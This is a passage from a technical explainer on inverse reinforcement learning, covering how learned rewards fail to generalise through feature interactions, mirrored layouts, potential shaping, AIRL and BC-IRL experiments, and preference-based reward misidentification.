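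An engineer could add a third feature that equals 1 when coffee and laptop occur together and 0 otherwise. Its true weight is the interaction, −10. But the feature is 0 in every demonstrated scene, so the new scene now lies outside the span and the weight stays at its prior. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0, the most probable prediction is still 0. However, the learner now remains uncertain about the new scene however many demonstrations it receives, and a cautious planner can take that into account, whereas without the third feature, more demonstrations of the first three scenes would make the learner increasingly certain of the wrong answer. The prior must still be wide enough to make a weight of −10 plausible, since that is ten standard deviations from the mean if the prior has variance 1.

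The additive model also fails when the recordings show the person refusing to carry coffee over a laptop, because it can't represent a penalty that applies only to the combination. Suppose the person repeatedly chooses between two otherwise identical routes, one over a laptop and one around it. In half the recordings the person's hands are empty, and they pass over the laptop half the time. In the other half they carry coffee and always go around. The cup is in the person's hand on both routes, so its weight cancels, and the model must fit both cases with a single laptop weight. The person passes over the laptop in a quarter of all recordings, so the best-fitting weight is log(0.25/0.75), or about −1.1. A robot with this weight avoids laptops unnecessarily when its gripper is empty. When it carries coffee, it passes over the laptop whenever going around would lower the reward by more than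 1.1, although the true penalty for carrying coffee over a laptop is 10.

Adding up feature counts over a path also loses information about which features occurred together. On one path, the person puts the coffee down and then reaches over the laptop. On another, the person carries the coffee over the laptop and then crosses the bare table with empty hands. Both paths can have the same number of steps with coffee and the same number over a laptop, so a reward based on those two counts must score them equally.

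### What the additive assumption saves

Additivity is an inductive bias that selects, from all the rewards that fit the first three scenes, the one with no interaction. Engineers accept it because they might otherwise have to learn a separate value for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of k yes-or-no features. For ten features, that is 1,024 values instead of ten weights. An additive learner can use one scene with none of the features and ten scenes with one feature each to predict the remaining 1,013 combinations.

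A model with fewer weights also needs fewer demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, when the model is correct and actions have predictable results, the squared error in the weights, measured by its effect on behaviour, is proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of demonstrations. A model with a separate value for each of 1,024 combinations has 1,023 free values, because one serves as the zero point. It would therefore need about a hundred times as many demonstrations as a model with ten weights to be equally accurate, even if the demonstrations covered every combination.

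A compromise is to add interactions only between pairs of features, which for ten features means 45 extra weights. This would cover coffee and laptops, but not a waterproof laptop case, which matters only when both coffee and a laptop are present. Each added interaction also needs demonstrations in which its features occurred together or could have done so.

The additive assumption works well when each feature matters to the same degree regardless of the others. An extra mile of motorway probably matters about as much to a driver whether or not the route also includes a left turn. The assumption fails when one feature determines whether another matters, as when being near a laptop matters only if you are carrying an open cup. Some researchers therefore build features that adjust to their context. If the demonstrations never include a combination, they can't show which case applies.

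### Which ambiguities change behaviour

A learner doesn't always need to find the true reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group rewards by the behaviour they produce and ask whether all rewards in a group lead to the same result for a particular use. If they do, the ambiguity is harmless for that use.

Some learners consider every possible reward function, including ones that depend on an action's outcome. For maximum-entropy and Bayesian experts, the rewards that fit a fully known policy then differ in only two ways. One is potential shaping, which gives some reward early and subtracts it later. The other redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Neither has any effect in the demonstrator's own environment, where all the rewards that fit the policy rank all policies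 in the same order. Linear rewards behave similarly under the span condition, because the demonstrator's behaviour has tested every choice available in that environment.

Demonstrations from an optimal expert determine less about the reward. If they include every best action in every state, all the remaining reward functions have the same best policies but may rank the other policies differently. That ranking matters if the robot can't carry out any of the best policies and must use another. If the expert shows only some of several equally good actions, the demonstrations may not even determine the full set of best policies.

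The guarantees no longer hold in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities change even slightly in a single state, every group contains pairs of rewards that are as far apart as their measure allows. Such pairs rank the policies in the new environment in virtually opposite orders.

They illustrate this with a grid on which an agent can choose to move up, down, left or right. In the demonstrator's grid the floor is slippery, so an agent that chooses right goes straight right or diagonally up or down to the right, each with probability one third. One reward gives 1 point for any of these three moves. Another takes away 1 point for going straight right but gives 3 points for one diagonal and 1 point for the other. Moves to the left have the same values with the signs reversed. Under both rewards, choosing right therefore averages 1 point, choosing left averages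 minus 1, and choosing up or down averages zero, so the agent behaves the same way. On a dry floor every move goes straight, so the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

The two rewards are confounded in the same way as the laptop and the papers. On the slippery floor, straight and diagonal moves always occur in the same proportions, so the demonstrations reveal only their combined value.

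A change in the discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9, and a rival reward adds 90 points for entering a detour and subtracts 100 points one step later. These cancel out for the demonstrator because 100 × 0.9 = 90. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later loss counts as 95 points, so the detour becomes 5 points worse. Scaling up both numbers in proportion can make this difference as large as we like.

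These theorems show what can go wrong but not how often, and a learner will rarely choose such contrived rewards. Still, Skalse and Abate prove that no rule for choosing from the feasible set, such as preferring small weights, can succeed for every possible true reward unless the rewards in each group already agree. If two people behave identically in the old environment but want different things in the new one, the learner receives the same data from both and must choose the same reward for each, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

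Ruling out some rewards in advance can help. If the reward depends only on the state and the chosen action, for instance, the slippery-floor ambiguity disappears. Restricting the learner to a few features can also help. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the reward becomes easier to identify with fewer features. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a condition for this: no nonzero weighted sum of the features may equal a potential-shaping reward, a weighted sum of the costs in any safety constraints, or a mixture of the two.

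Such a restriction is safe only if the true reward satisfies it. Assuming additivity removes all the ambiguity about coffee over laptops, but in the example above it does so by ruling out the true reward. Shortening the feature list can rule out the true reward too.

Skalse and Abate also consider requiring the learner to be right with high probability instead of always. If people's rewards are usually simple, the learner looks for a simple reward, and all the simple rewards that fit the data agree about the new environment, then the learner will usually be right. This is the best case for relying on a prior or averaging over the feasible set. Whether it applies depends on what people want, which demonstrations from the first environment can't establish.

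### More demonstrations or different ones

A weight may be uncertain because the demonstrations are too few or of the wrong kind. In the earlier example of laptops on stacks of papers, suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. In each demonstration, the person chooses between a route over both objects, which lowers the reward by 3, and an otherwise identical route that avoids them. The standard deviation of the combined effect falls from about 0.45 after 100 choices to about 0.05 after 10,000. Over the same range, the standard deviation of the laptop weight alone falls only from about 0.74 to 0.71, and it would stay at 0.71 after a million more.

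A hundred choices involving a bare laptop would then reduce it to between about 0.2 and 0.4, if the true laptop weight is between 0 and −3. Similarly, in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result, the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but only for the combinations of weights that affect behaviour in the demonstrated environment.

A different kind of feedback from the same environment may not help either. Skalse and colleagues found that most sources of data about a reward, including people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories, leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays fixed. They note that if a new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the method's inductive bias.

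Combining demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that the reward will transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the learner cannot identify it fully. But the environments have to differ in the features that matter, so demonstrations from a hundred rooms with different furniture won't separate the effect of laptops from that of papers if every laptop sits on a stack of papers. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes problems in which no number of experts is enough to identify the reward.

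In practice there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty. If one laptop in a hundred has no papers under it, the laptop weight is identifiable in principle, but the learner needs roughly a hundred times as many recordings to estimate it as if every laptop were bare. A yes-or-no test of identifiability would not show this difference. Such a test is also unreliable when the learner has only estimated the transition probabilities, because small errors can change the result. The 2022 study of multiple experts therefore also gives a condition that requires an eigenvalue to be large enough relative to the estimation error.

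## Why preferences fail to carry over to mirrored situations

A robot that has only seen someone avoid a laptop on the left may not avoid one on the right, depending partly on how its features describe the scene. If the only feature is distance to the laptop, a scene and its mirror image have the same reward, so the preference carries over. If each side has its own feature, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the robot can learn a preference about the left without learning anything about the right. Even with suitable features, a learned reward can fail in a mirrored room if it rewards the moves that led to the goal in the original room.

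### Ten obstacles on the left

Suppose a person chooses ten times between a clear route and an otherwise identical route that passes close to an obstacle on the left, and takes the clear route every time. No obstacle ever stands on the right. The robot has an indicator for each side: x_L is 1 if a route passes close to an obstacle on the left and 0 otherwise, and x_R is the same for the right. The reward is

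R = w_L x_L + w_R x_R

No available route has x_R = 1, so the log-likelihood, −10 log(1 + exp(w_L)), does not depend on w_R. With independent Gaussian priors of mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable value of w_L is −1.63, the same as for the ten refusals of the violin route, and the most probable value of w_R remains 0.

An engineer who expects people to treat the two sides alike can put that into the prior as a correlation r between the weights. Each weight keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the log-prior becomes, up to a constant,

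−(w_L² − 2r w_L w_R + w_R²) / (2(1 − r²))

Since w_R appears only here, its most probable value is where the derivative of the log-prior with respect to w_R is zero:

−(w_R − r w_L) / (1 − r²) = 0, so w_R = r w_L

Substituting r w_L for w_R makes the numerator (1 − r²)w_L², so the log-prior reduces to −w_L²/2. This is the same prior as in the one-weight calculation, so the left weight is −1.63 whatever the correlation.

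| Correlation r | Most probable left weight | Most probable right weight | Predicted chance of passing close on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.63 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −1.63 | −0.82 | 31% |
| 1 | −1.63 | −1.63 | 16% |

When r = 1, the formula divides by zero because the prior rules out any difference between the weights. If w is their common value, the reward is w(x_L + x_R). The sum x_L + x_R is a feature that indicates an obstacle on either side, so a perfect correlation between the weights is equivalent to using one shared feature.

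Setting r between 0 and 1 encodes a belief that the two sides are probably similar. One way to choose r is to split each weight into a part c that both sides share and a part d that has opposite signs on the two sides, so that w_L = c + d and w_R = c − d. If c and d are independent, r is (Var c − Var d) / (Var c + Var d). A correlation of 0.5 means that c has three times the variance of d.

If the weights for obstacles on the left and right are only partly correlated, learning the left weight shifts the estimate of the right weight without making it much more certain. When both weights start with a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the right weight still has a variance of 1 − r² after the left weight is known exactly. With r = 0.5, its standard deviation falls only from 1 to about 0.87, however many obstacles on the left the demonstrations include.

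### When the mirror image is wrong

A driver in a country where people drive on the right has ten chances to move into the left lane, which carries oncoming traffic, and stays put each time. The recordings contain no case with a free lane on the right. A single feature for leaving the lane in either direction would give a move to the right the same weight as a move to the left, −1.63, and the robot would avoid a safe lane. For a preference such as keeping to the right, the two weights have opposite signs, so a prior that correlates them negatively would be better. The ten recordings fit both assumptions equally well.

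A mirrored recording of driving in France is a good demonstration for Britain, where the traffic rule is mirrored too, but a bad one for France, because the reflection leaves out the traffic rule. A preference may therefore stay the same when everything relevant is reflected but not when only the listed features are. Some reflections are wrong for physical reasons. For example, swapping up and down affects whether coffee spills, although swapping left and right does not.

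Later evidence can correct a mistaken prior only if the prior allows the two sides to differ. Suppose the driver now gets ten chances to move into a free lane on the right and takes them all. The most probable weights are −a on the left and +a on the right, where

a = 10(1 − r) / (1 + exp(a))

With r = 0, a is 1.63. With r = 0.5, it is 1.18, so the learner has the right signs but its predictions are less confident than they should be. With r = 1, it is 0, and the learner predicts a 50% chance of moving in each direction, although the driver has behaved consistently 20 times.

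### Half of a symmetric feature

A learner that has to find its own features may find only one side of a symmetric feature. In the second *Goal completion* post, Armstrong considers how the learner with no feature for hard acceleration could discover one. It would compare its own plan with the pilots' flights and add the feature that best explains the difference. The natural candidates are accelerating by +2, by −2, and by 2 in either direction. Armstrong thinks +2 alone is an obvious guess but the two-sided feature may not be, depending on how the designer has organised the list of actions.

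If the learner adds only the +2 feature, it stops speeding up hard but still brakes hard. It can then reach the dock in 11 turns, one fewer than the pilots, for instance by moving 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 1 squares. But this plan includes two uncomfortable accelerations of −2, so its true penalty is 31, compared with 12 for the pilots' plan. Because the pilots never brake that hard, the learner adds the −2 feature in a second round. It would have needed only one round with the two-sided feature.

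The second round works because the pilots could have braked hard and chose not to. In the obstacle example, nobody had the chance to pass an obstacle on the right, so a learner with only a left-hand feature would have no mismatch to correct. The one-sided rocket features also have separate weights, and the flights don't necessarily make those weights equal.

Armstrong points out that a feature built to record exactly where the two policies differ would explain the difference perfectly but would probably fail elsewhere. The learner therefore needs a restricted or ranked list of candidate features before it starts. One option is to rank two-sided features highly. Armstrong suggests the learner could also ask people to review a candidate before adopting it.

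### Rewards tied to the training layout

A learner can have good features, identify the right goal and still learn a reward that fails when the room changes. The reason is a type of ambiguity that the previous section called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if the reward for moving from state s to state s′ changes from r to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

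where Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Along a trajectory, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. With discounting, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

All trajectories from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount. Engineers sometimes add such terms deliberately, because a bonus for getting closer to the goal speeds up training.

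The cancellation depends on crediting the potential of the state the agent actually reaches. If the learner attaches the bonus to the action instead, the bonus stays with that action even when the action starts to lead somewhere else. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) illustrates this with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The agent then returns to S. The true reward is +1 for being in A and −1 for being in B. A shaped version gives +1 for choosing a in S, −1 for choosing b, and nothing in A or B. Under either version, the agent always chooses a.

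If the destinations are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the agent switches to b under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, it keeps choosing a and collects a true reward of −1 on every visit to B. A robot would make the same kind of mistake if its learned reward included a bonus for turning left at a wall because the only gap used to be on the left. If the gap moved to the right, the bonus would reward the robot for turning towards a dead end.

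### A reward that depends only on the state

Fu and colleagues proposed to prevent this by learning a reward that depends only on the current state and so cannot include a bonus for an action. They call a reward disentangled for a set of environments if it produces the same best policy as the true reward in all of them. They prove two theorems about such rewards for a maximum-entropy expert, assuming that the true reward also depends only on the state.

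According to the first theorem, a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy in the training environment equals the true reward plus a constant, so it is disentangled for all transition probabilities. The theorem applies only when all states in the training environment are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

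The links matter because two rewards that produce the same maximum-entropy policy can differ only by γE[f(s′)] − f(s), for some function f of the state. If both rewards depend only on the state, this difference must be the same for every action, so every action in s must lead to the same expected value of f. When moves are predictable, all the states reachable in one step from s then have the same f. If links connect all the states, f is constant everywhere, and so is the difference between the rewards.

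Without the links, a learned reward can fail in a new environment. Suppose an agent on a chessboard must move one square horizontally or vertically on every turn. White squares are then linked only to white squares, and black squares only to black squares. Because the colours always alternate, a learner could subtract 1 from the reward of every white square and add γ to the reward of every black square without changing the agent's behaviour. If a new environment lets the agent stay where it is, the agent can collect the extra γ on every turn by staying on a black square.

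The second theorem is the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state if it gives the right policy under all possible transition probabilities. The three-state example proves this for rewards that depend on the action. Fu and colleagues also state it for rewards that depend on the next state, but potential shaping is an exception. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged under any transition probabilities.

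Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy assigns to the action. The classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce steps that the classifier attributes to the expert. The function h can absorb the shaping, so that g contains only the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that if moves are predictable, the states are linked and training succeeds completely, g equals the true reward plus a constant. To use the reward elsewhere, an engineer keeps g and discards h.

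*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests whether learned rewards carry over to changed situations. In the first test, an agent represented by a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, going around a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. The second test trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The reported scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

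| What the engineer transferred | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, for comparison | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Earlier method's reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Earlier method's reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward did almost as well as the true reward. The state-and-action version did slightly worse than the copied policy, and both sent the agent down the old path, which was now blocked. The earlier method, which classified whole trajectories instead of single steps, did badly with either kind of reward. Fu and colleagues found that it did poorly even in the original environment, and a state-only reward doesn't help if training fails.

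The maze test mirrors the route but keeps the same preference, which is to reach the goal, and the expert's recordings contain plenty of evidence of that preference. In the obstacle example, the missing information is how much the person minds an obstacle on the right. A state-only reward with separate left and right indicators would still give the right indicator a weight of 0.

The restriction also excludes preferences about actions. The rocket's passengers dislike hard acceleration itself, which a reward based on position and velocity can't express. Fu and colleagues compared both kinds of AIRL reward on imitation tasks where the environment didn't change. On one, a simulated running cheetah, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the version with actions scored 1,839.8.

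### When state-only rewards transfer

Other researchers had trouble reproducing such good transfer with AIRL. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite three such studies from 2020 to 2022 and ask whether the problem lay in the theory or the training. They replace the condition about linked states with the condition that P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. They prove that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy this condition, and conclude that the problem lay in the training.

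The rank condition is too weak to support that conclusion. It averages over the expert's actions, so it ignores whether different actions have different results. Suppose every action in a room moves the agent to a square chosen uniformly at random. P − I has the required rank, but the agent's choices have no effect, so we can't infer from its behaviour which squares it prefers. The room also satisfies Fu and colleagues' condition, since every state can lead to every other, and their proof has the same gap when outcomes are random.

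The condition in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* closes this gap by comparing actions. A single environment determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if every non-constant function of the state has an expected next value that depends on the action. In the random room, no function's expected next value depends on the action, so the reward is completely undetermined. When moves are predictable, the condition is equivalent to the one about linked states.

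The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are more convincing than their theorem. They compared PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns only from the current policy's behaviour, with SAC, which also reuses older behaviour. They argue that reusing old data makes the learned reward less stable but speeds up training a new policy once the reward is fixed. They tested five changes of environment, including a mirrored maze, mazes with different walls and ants with altered legs. In all five, learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly.

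*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, froze several learned rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch. A state-only reward transferred best, with a score of 0.809. With another reward, the share of voyages that reached the goal rose to 0.385 and then fell to 0.175 as training continued, because the policy learned to loiter in areas of high reward. The study concludes that reliable transfer depends mainly on the form of the reward and the stability of the training.

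Newer methods may do better on the mirrored maze. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*, a page on a benchmark-results site, lists May 2026 transfer scores of 96 for TRIRL and 6 for AIRL. The page gives no training details, and AIRL is so sensitive to these that differences in training could explain much of the gap. Some recent tests give the learner a little evidence from the new setting. *ConTraIRL* (2026), for example, changes the transition probabilities and the goal together, and gives the learner a fifth of the states from one expert trajectory in the new situation.

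### Adding mirrored demonstrations

An engineer can also augment the data with a mirrored copy of each demonstration, instead of changing the features or the prior. In the obstacle example, the copies show ten refusals to pass close to an obstacle on the right. With independent priors, both weights are then −1.63, the same as with a shared feature.

The copies contain no new evidence, though. If the engineer uses a shared feature and also adds the copies, the learner counts 20 refusals instead of ten, and the weight becomes −2.13. The engineer also has to mirror the room with the path. Otherwise, the copies contain no obstacle on the right for the person to avoid, and the weight for the right side does not change.

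*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies augmentation to groups of robots, using four rotations (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) and four reflections. The transformations change the robots' positions and directions of movement but not the distances between them. The method adds the transformed demonstrations to the data and also trains the classifier on transformed steps from both the expert and the learned policy.

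Adding transformed copies of the demonstrations provably never increases an upper limit on the error in the recovered reward, provided the transformations leave both the expert's behaviour and the environment unchanged. The limit depends on how well the data represent the expert's policy and the effects of actions, and the copies supply information about states that the original recordings missed. The proof would not cover a driver who keeps to the right, because the mirrored copy would keep to the left. Reducing this upper limit also doesn't guarantee a smaller error in every case.

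Tian and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks, in which robots had to gather in one place, chase a faster target or move in the same direction. They added it to two existing algorithms, one of them a multi-agent version of AIRL, and scores improved for every number of demonstrations they tried. Both parts of the method contributed. In the chase task with 1,000 demonstrations, one algorithm's score rose from −78.7 with transformed demonstrations alone to −70.9 when the classifier also trained on transformed steps.

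At one moment in the gathering task, a randomly chosen robot was towards the right of the group. The reward recovered with augmentation favoured accelerating left, towards the others, while the reward recovered without it favoured accelerating right. On real robots, augmentation reduced the total travel distance needed by the multi-agent version of AIRL by 13% in the gathering task (from 668.6 to 580.8) and by 17% in the chase (from 1,237.7 to 1,023.8).

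These experiments measured how much the methods could learn from a given number of demonstrations, but did not restrict the demonstrations to one side and then test the reward on the other. *MirrorDuo* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did run a one-sided test, but with policies copied from demonstrations, which map camera images to a robot arm's movements. Its results show how well mirrored copies can stand in for real demonstrations, but not whether a learned reward would transfer, because no reward was involved.

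Zhuang and colleagues flipped the images and mirrored the arm's recorded positions and movements to match. In one simulated task, they trained a policy on 200 demonstrations from one side of the table, using mirrored copies and techniques that make the policy less sensitive to irrelevant visual details. The policy succeeded 95% of the time on the original side and 93% on the mirrored side. In a second task, involving a coffee machine, the best policies succeeded about two thirds of the time on the original side and about a third on the mirrored side.

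A real arm did worse. It had learned to pick up a plush toy on the right and drop it in a bin on the left, and succeeded in 86.7% of trials. With the layout reversed, it succeeded in 20%. Training with both mirrored copies and five real demonstrations of the reversed layout raised this to 83.3%. The same five demonstrations without the copies gave only 3.3%, so the copies helped but needed a few real examples to go with them.

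One reason is that a flipped image differs from what the camera would see on the other side. The arm's wrist sticks out to one side, and flipping the image puts it on the wrong side. In simulation, moving the camera back so that more of the arm was visible reduced success on the mirrored side by about 30%. Rewards based on distances between objects, and the object-centred reward programs described later, would avoid this particular problem if the robot measured the distances correctly on both sides.

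Mirrored copies can also conflict with the real demonstrations. When the arm can turn an object either clockwise or anticlockwise, the person may consistently choose one direction, so the copies show the other direction in nearly identical scenes. Mirroring mostly helped when there were only 100 or 200 demonstrations, but with 500 covering both sides, it lowered success by one to three percentage points in two tasks. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that such conflicts caused the drop.

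## Why neural reward models overfit the demonstrated states

An engineer who gives a robot a feature for distance to the laptop has decided that all positions at the same distance earn the same reward. A neural network that computes the reward from joint angles or camera images has to learn such regularities itself. It can often fit the demonstrations more easily by assigning a high reward to the places the expert visited and a low reward everywhere else.

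### Rewards that mark where the expert went

Maximum-entropy training adjusts a network's parameters ψ with the same objective that it uses for feature weights. A very flexible network behaves almost as if every state had its own feature. Training then keeps lowering the reward of any state that the agent could reach but the expert never visited, as with the avoided violin, even if that state is right beside the goal. In practice, the smoothness of the network and the length of training limit how far the reward falls.

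In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this with a point that moves across a plane to a goal at the centre. They recorded four five-step demonstrations, one from each corner. AIRL, the adversarial method from the previous section, learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four recorded paths and uniformly low elsewhere. A useful reward would rise towards the centre from every direction.

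They then froze each learned reward and trained new policies on it from scratch, first from the old starting positions and then from new ones. The table shows the average squared distance from the goal at the end of a run, so lower is better. Every method except BC-IRL, which the next part explains, uses the maximum-entropy objective. Guided cost learning estimates Z, the sum over all possible trajectories, from a sample of them, and f-IRL matches the distribution of states the expert visits.

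| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, old starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Exact maximum entropy | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Each figure averages only three training runs, and AIRL's 0.53 has a standard error of 0.78, so its runs must have differed a lot. The deterioration of f-IRL is clearer because its standard error is 0.15.

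AIRL's reward also peaked very near the goal, since all four demonstrations ended there. The new policies found this peak and finished at 0.08 when they were trained for 15 million steps instead of 5 million. The reward therefore favoured the right destination but gave little guidance on how to get there. This is a milder fault than rewarding the wrong thing, although a robot with limited training time would fail either way.

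### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

BC-IRL, short for behavioural cloning inverse reinforcement learning, adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it imitates the expert. It uses two nested loops. The inner loop improves the policy's parameters θ under the current reward:

θ′ = θ + α × (slope of the expected reward with respect to θ)

where α is the size of the step. The outer loop compares the updated policy's action π_θ′(s) with the expert's action a in each demonstrated state s:

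L(ψ) = average of (π_θ′(s) − a)²

The reward parameters affect this loss only through the policy update, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂ψ = average of 2(π_θ′(s) − a) × ∂π_θ′(s)/∂ψ

Suppose the expert moves 1.0 to the right in some state and the updated policy moves only 0.6, so the error is −0.4. If a higher reward for some place on the right would have made the policy move further right, the derivative is positive and its product with the error is negative, so the outer loop raises that reward. This can happen even if the expert never visited the place, as long as the agent went there while exploring. Maximum-entropy methods use the agent's exploration only to estimate Z, which lowers the reward of the places the agent visits.

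Szot and colleagues update the policy once per reward update, starting from the previous policy because retraining from scratch each time would be slow. The outer loop therefore favours rewards that improve the policy's next step. In the point task, this produced a bowl-shaped reward that reflected the distance to the goal across the whole plane.

The results were less encouraging in a second version of the task, where an obstacle blocked the path to the centre, the agent started only in the top right corner, and the learner had 100 demonstrations. From new starting places, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward finished at 0.79, compared with 0.83 for exact maximum entropy and 1.42 for AIRL. BC-IRL's lead over exact maximum entropy is small relative to its standard error of 0.65, though Szot and colleagues count the result as a further success. A handwritten reward for getting closer to the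 goal worked better than the learned one.

The strongest evidence comes from a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its gripper within 10 centimetres of a goal in 20 steps. The 100 demonstrations used goals inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides. The tests used goals inside larger cubes, excluding the region covered in training.

| Side of the test cube | New policy on BC-IRL reward | New policy on AIRL reward | Old BC-IRL policy | Copied policy |
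|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 98% | 87% | 73% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 88% | 70% | 52% |
| 0.55 m | 78% | 34% | 49% | 39% |

In the largest cube, BC-IRL's reward more than doubled AIRL's success rate, and AIRL's reward did no better than copying the expert's actions. More demonstrations from the small cube did not help AIRL. In a version of the hardest test that also included the training region, AIRL succeeded 42% of the time with five demonstrations and 38% with 100.

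### Features that neither the expert nor the agent met

The arm's new goals were new values of a familiar quantity, position in space. BC-IRL can't learn about a violin in the same way if neither the expert nor the exploring agent ever encountered one.

Suppose the network has an input x that is 1 near a violin and 0 otherwise, and the demonstrations contain no violins. Each unit in the first layer multiplies x by its own parameter v and adds the result to its other inputs. Because x is 0 throughout training, the gradient of the loss with respect to v is also 0, so v keeps its random initial value. When a violin appears after training, its effect on the predicted reward depends on these random values. A violin could therefore raise the reward in one network and lower it in another trained on the same data. A linear model with a prior centred on zero would predict no effect, and a penalty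 on large parameters would push the network towards the same prediction.

When a robot works from camera images, a violin's pixels activate units that learned to respond to other things, because the network has no separate input for violins. The reward near a violin therefore depends on which of those units it activates.

Exploration doesn't always correct the reward outside the demonstrated states either, because BC-IRL's outer loop checks the policy only in those states. If a violin stands in a corner far from every demonstrated path, the agent may bump into it many times, but the violin's reward will change only to the extent that it affects what the policy does on those paths.

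*SR-Reward* (2025) takes the opposite approach, for cases where the agent can neither explore nor query the expert. It lowers the reward more for states and actions further from the demonstrations. A violin would lower the reward just because it was unfamiliar, even if the person didn't mind violins. This keeps the robot close to behaviour the expert has shown, but it also penalises new starts and goals.

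### Irrelevant details that identify the expert

When an adversarial method learns from camera images, its classifier can use spurious features to distinguish the expert from the agent. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) found that this problem grows as the agent improves. At first the agent moves clumsily, and the classifier can recognise the expert by its competent movements. Once the agent moves competently too, only irrelevant differences remain, such as where the objects were when the expert was recorded. The reward then no longer depends on how well the agent does the task, and the agent's performance declines.

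In one study, people demonstrated each of several simulated robot tasks 100 times. With the standard adversarial method, an agent learned to lift a block but failed when two other blocks lay nearby. An improved version of the method also did worse when the expert's gripper was a different colour from the agent's.

Their remedy uses images from the start of each recording, before the expert or the agent has made any progress on the task. A classifier that can tell the expert's early images from the agent's must be relying on irrelevant details. Whenever its accuracy on these images reaches 50%, training reverses its objective on them, so that it unlearns those details. Agents trained this way reached the expert's level on all four main tasks and were unaffected by the gripper's colour. However, the engineer has to know which images contain no information about the task. *Regularizing Adversarial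 Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) considers a different source of information. It uses demonstrations from several settings, which it notes engineers typically pool into one dataset.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A reward model can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still produce terrible behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this for rewards learned from comparisons, in which someone sees two trajectories and picks the better one. Their model of the choice is

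P(τ_B preferred to τ_A) = exp(r(τ_B)) / (exp(r(τ_A)) + exp(r(τ_B)))

The trajectories came from a trained expert policy, with between none and all of its actions replaced by random ones. The 324 trajectories gave 52,326 pairs, and the preferred trajectory in each pair was determined using a known true reward. A network learned a reward function from these pairs and was then frozen, and a policy was trained to maximise the learned reward.

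| Simulated task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a two-part arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one. The bad policy therefore resulted from errors in the learned reward, not from the training algorithm failing to optimise it.

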